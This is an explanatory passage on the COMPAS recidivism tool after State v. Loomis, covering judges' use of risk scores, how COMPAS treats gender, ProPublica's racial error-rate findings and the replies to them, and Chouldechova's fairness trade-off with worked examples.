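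Simplifying the warning's language made little difference, and neither did adding a statement that machine predictions had low accuracy. Only the combination of strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers had a clear effect. Participants then followed the advice less often, but mainly when it was closer to the truth. The warnings made them more sceptical but did not help them recognise bad predictions.

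The experiment supports the *Harvard Law Review*'s prediction, although the participants were not judges and were deciding on bail, not sentences. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of biased AI advice on people's decisions. The Wisconsin cautions may therefore have failed partly because of their content or the task.

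### What judges do with scores

The most rigorous field evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran the first randomised trial of risk scores with real judicial decisions. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for pretrial release decisions that has nine factors and published weights. Judges received the PSA's recommendation in some cases and decided without it in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that the trial covered 1,891 cases and that judges followed the recommendation about 70% of the time.

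Access to the PSA did not significantly change how often decisions proved too lenient or too harsh in light of later offending. A further analysis found that the PSA's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges made unaided, largely because the recommendations were harsher on cash bail. The trial gives little reason to think that judges blindly obey scores or that scores improve their decisions. Scores could still have changed decisions in individual cases, since better and worse decisions could cancel out in the average error rate.

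Judges also depart from scores at sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on Virginia, which introduced a sentencing tool in 2003. Judges there frequently overrode the tool's recommendations, and its influence declined over time. This weakens Green's concern about excessive deference, but he is also concerned that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases.

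Some judges override group predictions well. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who made pretrial decisions and found that a minority outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct. Bradley's expectation that judges would correct a group prediction with facts about the individual is therefore realistic for some judges but not all.

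Other research suggests that scores have larger effects. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. It found that people rated low risk became much less likely to be confined, people rated high risk became much more likely to be confined, and confinement fell overall. Other changes in the county over the same period could have contributed to these results. A county official had also told Angwin and colleagues that Broward used the scores for pretrial release, not sentencing.

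Tulane University reports a similarly favourable result from research led by Yi-Jen Ho. When the tool recommended an alternative to prison, recidivism was about 14% if the judge agreed and 25.71% if the judge chose incarceration. Ho concluded that following the tool would reduce both incarceration and recidivism. The comparison alone cannot establish this, because the people judges imprisoned may have looked riskier for reasons the tool did not record.

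### Wisconsin since the ruling

Eisenberg, Bryl and Fabelo tested an earlier risk tool on Wisconsin's own population, with the Department of Corrections' support, three years before the state adopted COMPAS (*Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument*, 2009).

For COMPAS, the state first addressed the norm group. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* used 17,593 assessments from community corrections and 3,546 from prisons to help the Wisconsin Department of Corrections choose a new one. The department's staff memo, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), took effect on 25 January, almost six months before the ruling. The caution about a national sample may therefore already have been out of date for new scores. The caution about the missing validation study still applied, because changing the norm group does not show whether high scorers reoffend more often.

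The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' instructions on using COMPAS were not entirely consistent. Angwin and colleagues quote a 2012 presentation in which corrections official Jared Hoy said staff could use the scores at every "decision point". In *COMPAS*, an undated department slide presentation, Hoy wrote that COMPAS is not an "In/Out Decision Tool". The state stopped putting the scores in PSIs while Loomis's appeal was pending, and the ruling allowed it to resume.

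There is little later evidence on Wisconsin sentences. In *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a University of Chicago bachelor's thesis, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) analysed the department's data and found that people with higher COMPAS risk levels returned to prison more often but did not tend to receive longer sentences. This would be expected if judges obeyed the ban on using scores to set severity, but also if they mostly sentenced according to the offence, as they would have without COMPAS.

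The thesis offers some support for COMPAS's validity in Wisconsin, but it does not replace a formal validation study, and Loudermilk Bhatia called for rigorous external validation. Bradley had said the cautions should change as new data became available. It is unclear whether Wisconsin had completed a validation study, revised the cautions or replaced COMPAS by 2026.

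## Gender, race and competing measures of fairness

Loomis's remaining due process claim was that a judge who considers COMPAS scores also considers gender, because COMPAS takes gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had held in *State v. Harris* (2010) that due process forbids a sentence based on race or gender, and that the defendant must prove the judge actually relied on one of them.

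### How COMPAS uses gender

The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS uses gender because Northpointe kept the formula secret. Rosenberg argued that COMPAS treats being male as a "criminogenic factor", a characteristic that raises predicted risk. A man would then score higher than a woman with an identical record because other men reoffend more often, and a judge who acted on the score would be punishing him for being male. The state's lawyers replied that the Department of Corrections gives men and women the same assessment and then compares each person with a norm group of the same gender.

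These methods can move a man's score in opposite directions. If his raw score is higher than those of 75% of a reference group containing both sexes, he receives an 8, which is high risk. If men tend to have higher raw scores than women, the same raw score might be higher than those of only 65% of men, so ranking him against men would give him a 7, which is medium risk. A woman with that raw score might rank above 85% of women and receive a 9.

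The available evidence favours the state's account. Northpointe's guide lists people of the offender's own sex as the default comparison group, and its printed equation for the violence scale has no term for gender. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods page for *Machine Bias*, reports that women in Broward County were 19.4% more likely than comparable men to receive a medium or high score for general recidivism. A penalty for being male should have made them less likely to receive one. On the violence scale, however, women were less likely to receive such a score. If Wisconsin did rank Loomis only against men, his gender probably lowered his scores.

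### The court's answers on gender

Bradley did not settle how COMPAS uses gender, because she thought the claim failed either way. Both sides appeared to accept that men, on average, reoffend and commit violent crimes at higher rates than women. She concluded that ignoring this difference would misclassify both men and women, and that using gender therefore improved accuracy and benefited both defendants and the justice system.

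That reasoning fits poorly with the state's account. Ranking men and women separately removes the average difference between them from the scores. In Broward County, ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with high scores. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use. A judge who assumed that a score of 8 meant the same risk for both sexes would overestimate women's risk. The court's five cautions do not mention this problem.

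Bradley also held that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. She compared the case with *Harris*, in which a trial judge had criticised an unemployed father whose child's mother worked. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld that sentence because the record showed that Harris was not his daughter's main caregiver and had been irresponsible in other ways. Those facts were about Harris himself, unlike the higher reoffending rate of men, which is a fact about other people. Loomis also had little chance of meeting the burden of proof, because Horne had not cited gender as a reason and Loomis could not see the formula to show how much gender had changed his score.

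Loomis's strongest precedent was *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had statistics showing that young men drove drunk more often, but the Court refused to let "loose-fitting generalities" about groups justify the difference. The case supports Loomis's point that a generalisation about men can be accurate and still be an unlawful reason to treat one man worse.

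However, *Craig* applied the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how governments may treat different groups, and Loomis had brought only a due process claim. Bradley therefore did not decide whether COMPAS would pass the *Craig* test, which requires a distinction by sex to be substantially related to an important public purpose. The federal government later told the US Supreme Court that the case did not cleanly present questions of gender or race.

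### ProPublica's analysis of race

Rosenberg mentioned possible racial discrimination in a footnote but added that the issue was not before the court. Bradley discussed it when she considered COMPAS's accuracy. She noted a concern that risk tools rate minority offenders as higher risk because of factors the offenders may not control, such as family background and education. She also cited studies suggesting that COMPAS predicted reoffending better for white people than for Black people.

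Her most recent source was ProPublica's analysis, published on 23 May 2016, seven weeks after the oral argument and seven weeks before the ruling. The court responded to it only by including race in its written cautions.

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. Its reporters matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people and treated any score from 5 to 10, the medium and high bands, as a prediction of reoffending. These are the results for general recidivism, with some percentages calculated from the published counts:

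| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high score, while white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score among those who did reoffend. The violence scale showed a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

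### The replies to ProPublica

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. The company's researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued in 2016 that a fair tool should have the same predictive value for both races. COMPAS comes close to this standard in ProPublica's own figures, where 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated higher risk went on to reoffend.

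A second reply came in September 2016 from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed 5,278 Black and white defendants from the same data and found almost equal accuracy, with an AUC of .70 for Black defendants and .69 for white defendants. People in the same risk band also reoffended at similar rates:

| Risk band | Black defendants who reoffended | White defendants who reoffended |
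|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high bands. But when they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were still 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Both rates were lower than with the bands merged, but the gap was larger in relative terms, so the objection does not rebut ProPublica's main finding.

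Flores and colleagues objected more persuasively that ProPublica had studied people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after conviction. The error rates in Broward County may therefore differ from those among convicted people awaiting sentence in Wisconsin. Flores and colleagues also stated that they did not endorse using risk assessments at sentencing. They were concerned that false claims of bias could discourage the use of tools that might be less biased than existing decisions.

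### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool with equal predictive value for two groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates if the groups reoffend at different rates. The reason is an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories:

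FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.

The identity comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates p(1 − FNR)N of them higher risk. For every correct higher-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

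Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in two groups of 900 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 450 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated higher risk | 270 | 180 |
| All people rated higher risk | 450 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 180 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 450 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 20% |

A higher-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is twice as likely to receive a higher-risk rating in group A as in the other group.

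If the developer lowered group A's false positive rate to 20% and kept the predictive value at 60%, the tool could rate only 225 people in group A higher risk, 135 correctly and 90 wrongly. It would miss the other 315 reoffenders, a false negative rate of 70%. Chouldechova calculated a similar figure for Black defendants in Broward County. If the false negative rate stayed at 40% instead, group A's predictive value would rise to 75%, and a higher-risk rating would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

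Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that estimate probabilities without a cut-off. They considered three fairness conditions. The first is that scores are accurate in each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk score reoffend. The other two are that the average score is the same in both groups among people who reoffend, and also among people who don't. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. A judge who estimated risk without COMPAS would face the same conflict.

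These results explain why some difference in error rates was unavoidable in Broward County, but not why the difference was so large. The false positive rate for Black defendants was about 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. With equal false negative rates and the same predictive values, the identity gives a ratio of about 1.4. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which meant rating more Black defendants as higher risk overall.

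Criminal history does not explain the whole difference either. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

### Which error matters more at sentencing

Which measure a court should prefer is not a mathematical question. A judge looking at a high score needs to know its predictive value, which is how often such scores prove correct. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is his chance of being rated higher-risk anyway. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attribute part of the COMPAS dispute to people using the word "fairness" without making clear how they measured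 it.

Whether the scores are fair also depends on what judges do with them. Chouldechova analysed a simple policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone rated higher risk. If the difference were one year, then based on the false positive rates in Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend would receive sentences averaging about 11 weeks longer than those of white defendants who did not. She noted that the effect could differ if a high score led to help instead of punishment.

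*Loomis* prohibits judges from using risk scores to set the severity of a sentence. But they may use low scores to divert people from prison, which can also produce a racial difference. In ProPublica's data, 65% of white defendants had low scores, compared with 41% of Black defendants. If judges offered alternatives to prison to everyone with a low score, more white defendants would benefit, including many who would go on to reoffend.

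Some people accept more false positives because they consider missed reoffenders more harmful. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false positive. Those estimates cannot settle whether that tradeoff is acceptable at sentencing, where a false positive may deprive someone of his liberty for a crime he would never have committed.

### Whether arrests measure offending

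In every figure in this dispute, a new arrest counts as a new offence. Chouldechova warned that many offenders are never caught. Police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI statistics. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the arrest data will exaggerate that group's base rate relative to the other's.

In the worked example, suppose 450 people in group B reoffended but police arrested only 300 of them. The true base rates would be equal, and 150 people in group B would be wrongly counted as non-reoffenders. Nobody could calculate the tool's true error rates without knowing how it had rated those 150 people. Equal predictive value for arrests therefore does not show equal predictive value for crime, and ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness.

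### Later reanalyses of the Broward data

Researchers have reused ProPublica's data many times, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how the reporters built the main sample. The reporters collected arrest records up to 1 April 2016, so they could follow people for two years only if COMPAS had scored them by 1 April 2014. They applied this cutoff to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had, which left 998 extra reoffenders in the data.

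Removing those people lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers the predictive values that Northpointe used in its defence, but does not show that they differ by race. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found little effect on the false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

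The original dispute was largely not about Hispanic people. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) studied them using a large dataset of pretrial defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact.

*Equal Confusion Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022), which uses COMPAS as its case study, proposes a single test to stop researchers from choosing whichever measure suits their argument. The test checks whether each kind of correct and incorrect prediction makes up the same share of every group. But even a perfect tool would fail if the groups reoffended at different rates, because it would correctly rate a larger share of one group as higher risk. The test can therefore show that outcomes differ without showing that the tool is at fault.

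### How US courts could judge the disparities

Unequal error rates alone would probably not win a constitutional case. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) links due process to the inputs a tool may use, and equal protection to the outcomes it produces. It cites *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court held that a law does not violate equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. Such an effect is relevant evidence, but a challenger must also show a discriminatory purpose. This would be difficult with COMPAS, which does not ask about race.

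Equal protection also requires governments to treat people in similar situations alike. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Court held that defendants who allege racial bias in prosecution must show that prosecutors did not charge similar people of another race. A court that applied this approach to COMPAS might compare Black and white defendants with the same answers. The tool would probably pass despite the racial difference in its error rates, because people with the same answers and the same norm group receive the same score.

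Nguyen and colleagues found that existing rules often cover a tool's inputs and its effects on groups, but not whether it treats similar individuals alike. They also found that some policies contradict each other on whether a tool may use certain demographic information. They suggest that auditors prioritize the characteristics that courts examine most strictly when governments treat people differently based on them. Under that approach, a tool's explicit use of gender would deserve attention even if it improved accuracy.

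Correcting the racial difference could create another legal problem. Chouldechova suggests that developers could sometimes balance error rates by using different cut-offs for different groups. A state that set those cut-offs by race would be openly classifying defendants by race, which courts review most strictly, and a Wisconsin judge who relied on the resulting ratings could violate *Harris*. Yet Wisconsin said it ranked men and women separately, which is a similar adjustment for gender, and Bradley accepted the use of gender because she thought it made the scores more accurate.
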